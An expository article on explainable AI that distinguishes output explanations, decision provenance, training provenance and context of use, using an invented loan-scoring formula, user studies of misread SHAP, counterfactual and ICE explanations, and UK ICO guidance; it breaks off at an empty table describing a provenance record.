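# Explaining an AI Decision: The Single Output, Its Origins and Its Context

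## What there is to explain about an AI decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which developers collect examples of a task instead of writing rules for it. A process called training then adjusts the numbers inside a program (the model), known as its parameters or weights, until its outputs closely match the examples. Banks use trained models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, and chatbots run on them. When a person or an organisation acts on a model's output, the people affected may want to know why the model produced it.

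People who ask for an explanation of an AI decision may want different things. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) uses two terms from the philosophy of science to distinguish what needs explaining, the explanandum, from whatever explains it, the explanans. If someone asks why a window shattered, the shattering is the explanandum and a thrown rock may be the explanans. In machine learning, the explanandum might be one output, the whole pattern of outputs, or a model's success on cases outside its training examples. The explanans might draw on the input, the inner parts of the model, the training data or the fitting procedure. The right answer also depends on which word in the question is emphasized. In Räz's example, the answer to "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" concerns who else was there, while the answer to "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" concerns what else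 there was to eat.

A borrower who asks "Why did the bank turn me down?" hasn't said what to compare the decision with, which could be, for example, a neighbour's successful application or what another bank's model would have decided. Räz points out that without such a contrast the question covers, in principle, the entire history behind the output, and that reciting this history would explain nothing because nobody could take it in. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that the full model and training set might amount to a complete explanation, but that no human reader would understand it. Any usable explanation therefore leaves out most of what happened, and the disagreement is over which parts it can omit.

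Much of XAI explains a decision by its input and leaves out its origins and context. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, object that as AI systems become part of everyday life, an account of a single decision point without its historical origins or social context "will not carry sufficient meaning". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, took nearly the opposite view. They wanted explanations that help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and they argued that none of this depends on explaining a system's internal logic. Their proposed explanations don't include how the model came to be.

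### Four levels

An *output explanation* describes how the input to a model led to one particular output. It takes the model as given. A bank gives an output explanation when it tells an applicant that a missed payment lowered the score.

*Decision provenance* is the record of the data, processing steps, systems and people that led to a particular decision. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed the term in *Decision Provenance* because a decision often comes at the end of a chain of systems that belong to different organisations. For example, a sensor feeds a model, the model's output goes into a database, and a second model elsewhere reads the database and triggers an action. Studying the second model will not reveal a fault in the sensor. Their proposed records cover who supplied and received the data, how each system processed it, how the systems were set up at the time, and what staff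 did. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds business processes and the state of the workflow.

Singh and colleagues set out a concept and a research agenda, not a working system. Kalo and Guha (2025) observe in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* that provenance records are often too detailed, and too detached from the user's situation, to explain much by themselves. Singh and colleagues also count the sources of a model's training data as decision provenance. The term is more useful if it covers only the record of what led to a single decision, because a mistake in one person's file and a flaw in the training data need different repairs.

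*Training provenance* is the data, labels, rewards and design choices used to create the model. Labels are the right answers attached to training examples, and rewards are scores used in training to make some outputs more likely than others. One way to study this level is *training data attribution*, the estimation of which training examples most affected a given output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes its simplest form, leave-one-out, which involves removing one example, retraining the model and measuring how much the output changes. Testing every example in a training set of a million would require a million retrainings, and the method would still miss cases where two examples matter only in combination. Most later techniques approximate the result without retraining.

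*Context of use* is the organisation, rules, people and purposes around a model when someone acts on its output. It includes who chose the model, what they wanted from it, and what a member of staff may do with the result. Räz allows explanatory questions to go all the way to why an organisation makes this kind of decision at all. (An account that reaches the institutions and inequalities behind a model's data and use is a *socio-structural explanation*, and UK guidance draws a related line between *outcome-based* explanations of a particular result and *process-based* ones about how people designed and ran the system.)

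### A loan refusal, starting with the output

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

The bank lends to anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant earns £30,000, has one missed payment on file, and has lived at the same address for a year. The score is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the bank refuses the loan. The formula and applicant are invented, and a real scoring model would have far more inputs, but anyone can check the arithmetic in this one.

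One way to explain the score of 4 is *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output. Measured from zero, the shares are +6 for income, −3 for the missed payment and +1 for the address, so income is the largest influence and counts in the applicant's favour. But nobody compares borrowers with a person who has no income and no address. A typical applicant with £35,000, no missed payments and two years at the address scores 9. Our applicant scores 5 points less, 1 because of income, 3 because of the missed payment and 1 because of the address, so in this comparison the missed payment matters most. Both lists are correct answers to different questions, namely why the score is 4 rather than 0 and why it is 4 rather than 9.

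The choice of comparison is the only complication with a formula this simple. In a large neural network the features interact, so researchers need indirect methods, which Zhang and colleagues sort into three families. Methods in the first family change or remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. An early one covers patches of an image with grey squares to produce a *saliency map*, which highlights the regions with the most influence. The Shapley value, a refinement from game theory, is the average change in the output when a feature is added to every possible combination of the others. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so the popular tool SHAP approximates the result. The second family computes gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. For the loan formula the gradients are 2, −3 and 1 for every applicant,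 so they show how sensitive the score is to each feature but nothing specific to this applicant. The third family, whose best-known member is LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near the input in question. Eight well-known methods are versions of this last idea with different definitions of "near" and different measures of fit, which helps explain why two of them can disagree about the same output.

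A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, also about a loan, the bank refused because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have agreed if it had been £45,000. In their definition, all other variables stay constant, and an ideal counterfactual alters as little as possible.

The invented applicant has at least three counterfactuals. Without the missed payment, the score is 7. With an income of £35,000 it is 5, and with a second year at the address it is also 5. None of these is clearly the smallest change, because there is no natural way to weigh £5,000 against a year, and Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what a person can change. The applicant can easily wait a year but cannot undo the missed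 payment. They also allow for changes that happen together. For example, if the better-paid job is in another town, the applicant's years at the address drop to zero, the score is 7 − 3 + 0 = 4, and the bank refuses the loan again.

Feature attributions and counterfactuals of this sort are *local* explanations because each covers one output. A *global* explanation covers how the model behaves across inputs, and it can supply some of what local ones lack. Räz notes that complete knowledge of a model's inputs and outputs entails the answer to every counterfactual question about it. The loan formula is a global explanation of this complete kind. Anyone who has it and the threshold can work out the result for any applicant without separate counterfactuals.

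But the formula doesn't show why a weight is −3 and not −1. Methods that produce global explanations usually don't either, because they start from a model that is already trained. Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines post-hoc interpretation as the use of an interpretability method after the model is trained, and divides one large group of such methods into local and global. Räz calls an explanation "post-optimization" if it leaves the fitting procedure out of both the explanandum and the explanans, and he puts the usual XAI methods in that class. A global explanation covers all inputs instead of one, but it still takes the trained model as fixed.

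Some researchers, most prominently Cynthia Rudin, argue that organisations should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The loan formula is as readable as a model can be, but it still leaves three things about this refusal unexplained.

### The same refusal at the other three levels

To explain the decision's provenance, the bank first traces the missed payment through its records and finds that it belongs to someone else. Perhaps a credit agency merged the files of two people with the same name. With the right file, the applicant has no missed payments and scores 7.

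The counterfactual was still accurate, because the formula would have given a score of 7 without a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactuals describe what a system "believes", which need not match reality. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The trust does depend on the star sign, even though the star sign has no bearing on whether the person is trustworthy.

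Now suppose the missed payment is genuine. The bank got the weight of −3 by fitting its formula to loans from a financial crisis, when borrowers who missed one payment often went on to default. Fitting it to newer loans gives −1. If the other weights stay the same (in practice refitting would probably shift them too), the applicant scores 6 − 1 + 1 = 6 and gets the loan. Checking the applicant's file would not have revealed this, because the file is correct.

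The bank's managers chose the cutoff of 5 based on how much risk they were willing to take, rather than deriving it from the data. A bank more willing to lend might have chosen 4. The bank also allows a loan officer to override the score. A full answer to "why did the bank refuse me?" therefore includes the bank's risk policy and the officer's decision not to override the score.

| Level | Remedy | Who can carry it out | Who else it affects |
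|---|---|---|---|
| Output explanation | Earn £5,000 more or stay another year, then reapply | The applicant | Nobody |
| Decision provenance | Correct the file and score it again | The bank's records staff or the credit agency | The person who really missed the payment |
| Training provenance | Refit the formula to newer loans | The model's developers | Every applicant with a missed payment |
| Context of use | Override this refusal, or lower the threshold | The loan officer, or the managers | Nobody if the officer overrides; everyone who scores from 4 up to 5 if the threshold falls |

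Which level of this table matters depends on what went wrong, so the lower levels shouldn't be read as deeper explanations. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the weight of −3 should be multiplied by zero, and refitting the formula on newer loans wouldn't help this applicant. If the applicant did miss the payment, searching the records for an error is a waste of time. The applicant usually doesn't know in advance which kind of problem it is.

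Even on a sceptical view, the output explanation is useful here. An applicant who has never missed a payment, but hears that a missed payment lowered their score by 3 points, knows which entry to dispute. This supports the view of Wachter and colleagues that explanations should give people grounds to contest a decision. But it works only if the bank mentions the missed payment. A bank that reports just one small, practical change might tell the applicant to wait a year. That advice would be accurate and easy to follow, but the error would stay in the file and the applicant would lose a year because of somebody else's debt.

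### Source, depth and scope

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) gives an early and unusually clear account of the difference between explaining an output and explaining the model behind it. The paper was posted to arXiv only in February 2026, but the journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* published it in 2018. Sheh and Monteath proposed three dimensions as a vocabulary for matching the explanations an application needs with those a technique can supply.

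*Source* is where the explanatory information comes from. An *Introspective* explanation draws on the process that produced the decision and keeps that process's meaning in a form people can follow. A *Post-Hoc Rationalisation* comes from outside that process, for instance from a second program that observes inputs and outputs and constructs an account to fit them. Explanations can fall anywhere between the two. A post-hoc account may fit every decision so far and fail on the next, and in general the only way to find out where it fails is to test more cases. The recipient may be unable to tell it from an introspective one. A printout of all the weights and activations in a neural network would technically qualify as fully introspective, but nobody could understand it for any serious problem.

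*Depth* can be *Attribute* or *Model*. An Attribute explanation describes how the existing model used the attributes of the input to reach a decision. Sheh and Monteath divide this into *Attribute Identity* (which attributes counted, as in a saliency map) and *Attribute Use* (how they counted, as in the branches of a decision tree, a model made of successive if-then questions). A Model explanation also includes how the model arose from training data and background knowledge. Their example is an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image led to the mistake, and also what in the system's development led to it, since this may show where else the system will go wrong and how to fix it. Another example is a service robot that takes the long way around a building "because Fred told me to go that way last week",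 a reason that can't be found in its current surroundings.

*Scope* can be *Justification*, which explains a specific decision or group of decisions, or *Teaching*, which helps a person understand the system more generally. Teaching includes showing other cases that the system treats as similar, describing the difference between two categories, and answering "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?" Wachter and colleagues offer something close to that last answer as the explanation of an individual decision, so the line between local and global explanations is not sharp.

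Two options on each of three dimensions make eight combinations, and different uses need different ones. Sheh and Monteath think that a plausible post-hoc story is enough for a service robot. Accident investigators and regulators need Introspective explanations at Model depth, whether for one decision or for the system's behaviour in general. (The published passage swaps the labels Depth and Scope, but the definitions make the intended meaning clear.) Decision trees can supply all eight combinations if developers keep the right information from training. But a tree breaks even a boundary as simple as "y equals x" into many small rules, which are about as informative to a human as the weights of a neural network.

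Sheh and Monteath complained that Model explanations were "largely forgotten" in XAI. That is no longer true of research in general. Zhang and colleagues list well over a dozen methods for tracing outputs to training data, most of them from 2019 or later. But they also report that the researchers who study input features, training data and internal components have worked largely separately, and the standard XAI methods that Räz described in 2024 still leave training out. The complaint is more accurate about the explanation a person is likely to get when they ask for one.

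Depth, as Sheh and Monteath define it, covers output explanation and training provenance but leaves out decision provenance and context of use. In the loan example, the crisis-year origin of the −3 is a Model explanation, and the effect of the missed payment on the score is an Attribute explanation. The mix-up between two people's files has no obvious place in the scheme, because both depths begin from the input as the system received it. The managers who set the threshold have no obvious place either.

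### Other things that people call levels

Several frameworks sort explanations into "levels" but mean something else by the word. In two of them, the levels track how well an explanation serves its audience. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) modelled their levels on the grades of driving automation. A Level 0 system gives no explanation. A Level 1 system gives a single type of explanation, and they place LIME and SHAP here. Level 2 adds an alternative type, such as a sentence alongside a highlighted image. A Level 3 system fits the explanation to what the recipient already knows, and a Level 4 system holds a conversation. They knew of no work at Levels 3 or 4 at the time.

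*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of explanation. The algorithmic level stays faithful to the model and draws on expert knowledge of the field. At the human-centred level, users refine the explanation through interaction. The social level is for the general public and uses language models to put the technical findings into ordinary words. The paper also discusses citizen juries and participatory audits at this level. But all three levels explain a trained model's prediction for an individual case. A bank could satisfy the top level of either framework with a clear conversation about the loan formula, and the applicant might never learn that the missed payment was someone else's.

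Dazeley and colleagues define levels of explanation for the AI agent's own reasoning, adapted from the study of animal behaviour. A *reactive* explanation covers the agent's response to its immediate input. A *disposition* explanation adds its goals, beliefs or memories, a *social* one adds its model of what others are thinking, and a *cultural* one adds what it infers others expect of it. A separate *meta-explanation* covers how the agent arrived at its explanation. These levels suit a self-driving car, which might slow because a pedestrian seemed about to cross. But "social" here refers to the car's predictions about other people, not to the company that put the car on the road. The scheme also has no level for the historical origins whose absence they regret. The loan formula has no goals and no model of anyone's mind, so in their scheme every explanation of its score is reactive and leaves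 out the crisis-year data and the bank's choice of threshold.

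## What readers wrongly infer from the explanation of one loan decision

An accurate output explanation can still leave its reader with false beliefs about a decision. In several experiments, people mostly read an explanation correctly but then drew a conclusion it didn't support. One possible remedy is to add what output explanations leave out, such as the records behind the decision or the origins of the model. Another, which would take less work, is to write output explanations that make their limits clear.

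### Alex's score of 31

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) set up a fictional lender using a standard collection of home-credit records. They trained a small neural network on six facts about each borrower, including the share of available credit already used, the percentage of repayments made on time and the number of past loans. The network scored each applicant for a higher credit card limit from 0 to 100, and the lender approved anyone who scored 50 or more. An applicant called Alex scored 31.

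The researchers explained this score in three ways. A *local feature importance* chart, computed with SHAP, showed how far each factor pushed Alex's score up or down from an average baseline. A counterfactual gave the smallest set of changes that would get Alex approved. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot had a curve for each of the six factors, showing how Alex's score would change if only that factor varied.

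Nine people with no training in machine learning looked at the explanations one at a time and used each one to answer four questions. No single explanation supports answers to all four, but participants rarely concluded that an answer was missing. The table shows how many of the nine drew each unsupported conclusion.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
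| Which three factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of a factor help or hurt? | Supported | 4 | 6 |
| Would raising a factor raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Supported |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Supported | Supported |

One participant reasoned that three factors in the importance chart had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The invented loan formula (2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years at the address) shows why this inference is wrong. Compared with a typical applicant's values, all three features lower the refused applicant's score. More income or more years at the address would raise it, but a second missed payment would cut it from 4 to 1. Hardly anyone would think that missing more payments helps, but it is easier to make that mistake about the number of past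 loans.

Seven of the nine people assumed that the factors in the counterfactual had mattered most. In the loan example, one more year at the same address would be enough for approval. Yet compared with a typical applicant, the missed payment had lowered the score by three times as many points as the short stay had. All nine people also ranked the factors by the shape or steepness of their ICE curves. A steep curve shows that a factor could change the score a lot, but that factor may have had little effect on this applicant's score.

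In one place, the table makes the ICE curves look better than they are. All nine participants added up effects from separate curves to work out what Alex should change. Each curve holds the other factors fixed, so the total can be wrong if the factors interact, as they usually do in a neural network.

A single dashboard then combined all three explanations, which together contained every answer. People still tended to pick the explanation they found easiest and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the factors from the ICE curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to match, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the importance chart and ignored it.

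At this stage the participants also had to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. They assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for the other applicant. This would have been correct for the loan formula, because its weights are the same for everyone. But in a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, and Alex's explanations don't show how much. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term adapted from software engineering. A leaky explanation leaves out details of how it works that readers need to judge whether their further inferences are valid.

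Nine interviews are few, and they may exaggerate the problem, since a question from an interviewer suggests that there is an answer.

### When "cannot infer" is one of the options

In an earlier, larger experiment, reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people in the UK explanations of disease-risk predictions. The models were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that every explanation was faithful, so they could attribute wrong conclusions to how participants read the explanations. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true or false, with an explicit option to say that a statement was impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first statement.

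On the first kind of statement, 85% were right with a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary, 68% with a ranking of the features by overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with the full written-out model. On the second kind, readers of counterfactuals did best, but they recognised only 39% of the statements as impossible to infer. People who did well on the first kind were not significantly better at the second. Among those given the importance ranking or the written-out model, people who thought they could answer an unanswerable statement were also more confident than those who didn't.

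The paper concludes that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Readers of the two easy charts did not do significantly worse on the unanswerable statements than readers of the written-out model, which was among the hardest to understand. Counterfactuals did mislead fewer people, but four types of explanation aren't enough to establish a general rule. The evidence is much clearer that, with all four types, people were better at reading the information given than at noticing what was missing.

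### A guide that points out the limits

Xuan and colleagues first tried to correct their interviewees' misreadings with an ordinary chatbot, which answered each question by showing a suitable explanation. People got the information they wanted, but many kept their misreadings. One read about feature importance and still believed that the factors in a counterfactual were the important ones.

The Explanation Navigator, their improved chatbot, adds a check on whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. A language model identifies what the user wants to know and compares it with a written entry on the explanation's purpose, how the software generates it, and what nobody can conclude from it. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot first explains why and then shows one that can. For example, if a user looking at an ICE curve asked which factor matters most,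 the chatbot would reply that the curve varies one factor while holding the rest fixed, so it doesn't measure how much that factor contributed to the current score. It would then show the importance chart. Ordinary code computes the charts, so the language model doesn't make up the numbers. The model does choose which chart to show, and it chose correctly in 83 of 100 cases that the researchers checked.

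They tested the guide online with 316 people, each of whom saw either importance charts or ICE curves. Some got only the explanation and a short note (54 people for each type). Others used a restricted guide that pointed out limits but offered no second explanation (53 and 52), and the rest used the full guide (51 and 52). After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, with the guide switched off. For six of the ten, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of those six that people got right:

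| Explanation | No guide | Limits only | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without a guide, people with ICE curves probably did worse than they would have by guessing, since most of the questions had three or four options. The guide made a large difference. One might suspect that it simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often, but then they should have done worse on the four answerable questions. They did better. With importance charts, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. (The overall scores in the paper for these two groups are four to five points higher than the separate figures imply.)

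The test conditions were also favourable, since someone reading a refusal letter at home will rarely have had as much practice as the guided groups. People in those groups took about six minutes longer, had instructions to look for what the explanation could and couldn't show, and answered the questions straight afterwards. They still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### Ranges instead of single values

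Putting more into the explanation can also prevent bad guesses. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had 252 people in the US play loan applicants whom a model had turned down. About half saw point-based counterfactuals, which give a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The others saw region-based ones, which give a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and guarantee approval if every feature falls within its range. People who saw ranges averaged 9.24 out of 12 on questions about the system, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. Understanding did not differ significantly between people who saw the information as a table, a sentence or a number line.

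The participants' accounts suggest why. Of the 125 people shown point-based counterfactuals, 45 judged a new application by how close it seemed to the approved one. This can fail because a nearby application may be on the other side of the cutoff. Only 14 of the 127 people shown ranges relied on closeness, while 59 checked whether the values fell inside the range.

Part of this advantage came from the test's design. A third of the questions asked which feature, if changed slightly, was most likely to turn an approval back into a refusal. People can read this from ranges but not from a single point. The test also had no "cannot tell" option, so it measured how well people use extra information rather than whether they notice when it is missing.

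A later experiment found a weaker benefit. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Only ranges led to significantly better estimates than no explanation, but they were not significantly better than the other types of explanation. None of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's output for a new house.

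Ranges also didn't explain why the system had picked those values. When VanNostrand and colleagues asked whether the explanations were clear, 69 of the 252 participants expressed confusion about this. One understood why the system had rejected the loan but added that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". Some of the advice was strange, such as asking for a larger loan to get approval. The researchers had deliberately included counterintuitive cases, so a real lender might face fewer complaints. They also point out that strange advice can have a sensible business reason. A bank may reject a loan that is too small to be profitable, and a microlender may turn away people who earn too much. A counterfactual won't include those reasons, however wide its ranges are. Without them, a few participants suspected that the system was "predatory" or "sketchy".

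### Advice to raise your income

The problems so far come from reading too much into an explanation. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that advice can also fail when the reader takes it exactly as written. Their criticism covers both counterfactuals and the short lists of main reasons that US lenders give to people they refuse. Both mention only a few features.

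Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every $10,000 of income and 1 point for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with 12. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 8 + 3 = 11. The lender advises earning $5,000 more, which is correct on paper, since 9 + 3 = 12. The numbers are invented, but Barocas and colleagues use the same two features. Here are three things the applicant might do:

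| Action | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a job that pays $10,000 more | $50,000 | 0 | 10 | Refused |
| Get a $2,500 raise after six months | $42,500 | 3.5 | 12 | Approved |
| Stay for another year with no raise | $40,000 | 4 | 12 | Approved |

As with the better-paid job in another town, an action that raises income also changes another feature. The applicant who changes jobs gets twice the recommended increase in income and is worse off than before, while the one who stays needs only half the recommended increase, or none.

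An applicant who knows the whole formula still has to choose between these options. The choice depends on how soon they need the money and whether anyone is offering them a better job. It may also depend on things unrelated to credit, such as a sick relative or the health insurance that comes with a new employer. The model contains none of this information. The usual methods decide which change is "smallest" by comparing features by the spread of their values in the training data, which has no connection to how hard either change would be for this applicant.

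One assumption about the model is that its lending rules are *monotonic*, meaning that further improvement never hurts an applicant's chances. If they aren't, an applicant can exceed the recommended value and still be refused. Advice on how to get a loan at a high interest rate may be useless to someone who would only accept a low one. Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so the advice can become outdated before the applicant has finished following it. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed.

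A lender could try to give better advice by learning about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices. The lender could instead offer many alternatives, or a tool for trying out changes, and let applicants use what they know about their own lives. But with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest is worth exploring.

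### Explanations that come with their limits

Defenders of output explanations can reply that many of these failures come from bad design. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) develop this reply most fully in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They want the provider of an explanation, who has access to the model, to spell out what the recipient can and can't conclude from it.

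A refused applicant who is told that $10,000 more in savings would have led to approval would naturally assume that $12,000 more would also do. They would also expect this counterfactual to hold in two years, when they are two years older, and to apply to similar people. A complex model can violate all of these assumptions. A counterfactual is *stable* if each feature has a lower and an upper limit such that the model approves every application within those limits. A stable counterfactual provably gives real information about the model's behaviour, while one that is neither stable nor valid for similar applicants does not. The limits could still be too narrow to be useful, so the explanation has to include them.

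Their sample card recommends opening a savings account and saving 100 DM. It says the advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but that a new job or a change in the number of dependants could alter the result. A similar card for the invented lender would say that the applicant must stay in the current job, which would prevent the failure in the first row of the table.

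Günther and colleagues designed a second card for SHAP. A doctor who sees on a plot that older patients have higher SHAP values for age may wrongly conclude that a particular patient's predicted risk would rise with age. The prediction is the sum of an average and the SHAP values of all the features, and the other features' SHAP values may change when age does. In one of their examples, the plot slopes upwards while the patient's predicted risk falls. The card adds a band to the plot showing how much the prediction can change. If the band is very wide, the plot can't support the doctor's conclusion.

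The paper's main contributions are mathematical proofs, sample cards and a legal analysis, and they don't include a user test. The evidence that warnings work comes from other studies. In the Navigator study, pointing out limits helped, but pointing them out and then answering the question helped much more. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments on a different misreading, with 364 people in total. Participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some were told, for instance, that an AI system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Across nine such factors, these people recommended the changes more strongly than those who saw only the prediction. The effect was weaker when participants were told that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily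 causes.

These results support the reply on misreadings, because better explanations reduced them, sometimes by a lot, without any information about the model's origins or the lender. The reply also answers part of the objection from Barocas and colleagues. Neither the bank's training data nor its risk policy records whether the applicant has a sick relative, so adding them to the explanation would not help. Clear ranges at least let applicants combine the advice with what they know. Researchers can also choose features with the applicant's options in mind. *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, a 2024 paper on explanations for people denied credit, judges a feature by how many of those people could get approved by changing it.

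People who understand the limits of an explanation may still lack the information they need. People got credit in the Navigator test for recognising that an explanation couldn't answer a question, but the test's questions covered only how the six factors affected scores, not errors in Alex's file or the reason for a pass mark of 50. When people typed their own questions, 77.5% went beyond the explanation on screen, though the instructions had encouraged them to probe its limits. The full guide had no second explanation for about a third of these, mostly requests to clarify terms or broader questions about the model.

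The sample loan card has a similar gap. It lists the conditions under which its advice holds, but omits that the loans behind the model are more than twenty years old. Its savings target is in Deutsche Marks, which Germany replaced with euro cash in 2002. The card is only a demonstration on a standard dataset.

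## A loan system that explains decisions from its own records

An applicant may want to know where a lender got its data, or whether a person looked at the application before the lender refused it. Feature attributions and counterfactuals don't provide this information. Since 2020, UK guidance has encouraged organisations to answer such questions. Around the same time, a group of computer scientists and lawyers built a loan system that answers some of them automatically from the record it keeps of each decision.

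### Six types of explanation

The main British guidance on the subject is the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which came out in May 2020. The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, was the UK's data protection regulator at the time, and the Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. One chapter, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types of explanation and splits each into a *process-based* part, about good practice in designing and using the system, and an *outcome-based* part, about one particular decision. For a loan refusal, four of the types might look like this:

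| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the lender made sure it could explain its model's results | Which factors led to this refusal, in everyday language |
| Data | Where the training data came from and how the lender checked them | Which data about this applicant the lender used, and who supplied them |
| Responsibility | Who designed, supplied and manages the system | Whom to ask for a human review, and what the reviewer will consider |
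| Fairness | How the lender looked for bias in the data, the design and the staff's use of results | Whether the lender treated this applicant like similar ones |

The other two types are *safety and performance*, which covers the steps taken to make a system accurate, reliable and secure, and *impact*, which covers the system's effects on individuals and society.

The outcome-based rationale is an output explanation. The outcome-based data explanation belongs to decision provenance, the process-based data explanation belongs to training provenance, and responsibility is part of the context of use. The guidance therefore covers all four levels, but organisations should choose what to include based on the decision and the audience, which might be the person affected, a member of staff who has to pass the explanation on, or an auditor.

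This emphasis on context came partly from ICO research, which found that the information people want depends on the person, the kind of decision, the data and the setting. Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Draft Guidance On Explaining Decisions Made With AI* lists domain, impact, data, urgency and audience as the contextual factors organisations should consider.

The choice of model matters mainly for the rationale, because some models are easier to explain than others. A hospital or a lender can record where its data came from no matter which model it uses.

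The guidance has never been a statutory code of practice, as Leslie and Briggs (2021) note in *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, a workbook that summarises it. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The ICO had promised in *Our plan of action* that this code would cover transparency and explainability. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026. Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the code as forthcoming.

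### Thirteen questions about a loan

In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) describe a three-month project with the ICO to find out how much of this a computer could explain by itself. They invented a lender that uses a machine-learning model to predict the probability that a borrower won't repay. The system automatically refuses the loan if the probability is above 50% and approves it if the probability is below 20%. A loan officer decides the cases in between. In the online demonstrator, software plays the officer.

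The researchers held two workshops with experts at the ICO. They began with questions people might ask about a loan decision, given their rights under data protection and equality law. They grouped the questions, wrote sample answers, and worked out what the system would have to record to produce those answers. The order was important because the system can't include a fact in an explanation if it never stored that fact.

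They ended up with thirteen categories of explanation, eight about the concerns of individual applicants and five about those of the lender. The demonstrator covers eight of the thirteen:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's questions | Did a person take part? Which types of data did the lender use, and which did it ignore? Where did the data come from? Are they correct? Are they up to date? | Did the lender treat me like others with the same profile? Did it refuse me because of my gender? |
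| Lender's questions | Is the system accurate enough? Who did what, and when? | How did staff choose the threshold? Has anyone reviewed past loans for discrimination? How often does someone check the system? |

The researchers left out the questions about fairness because there was no agreement on how to define it. The questions about thresholds and regular checks also posed a problem because their answers come from human processes outside the software, which a lender would have to document separately. The demonstrator can therefore show which threshold applied to an applicant but not why the managers picked it.

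### The record of application 48

The demonstrator stores its records in PROV, a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium. PROV has three basic kinds of item. An *entity* is a thing such as a loan application, a credit score or a trained model. An *activity* is something that happened, such as a review. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility.

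Named relations connect the items. An activity *used* the entities that went into it, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* the activity that produced it. An entity that came from another *wasDerivedFrom* that other entity. The relation *wasAttributedTo* links an entity to the agent responsible for it, and *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to the agent responsible for it. A computer that carries out a task for a company *actedOnBehalfOf* the company.

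The sample record that Huynh and colleagues publish concerns application 48, from a fictitious plant operator in Arizona with an income of $90,000. The applicant wanted to borrow $35,000 over five years to consolidate debts, and the lender refused. This is a simplified version of the graph, starting from the refusal:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
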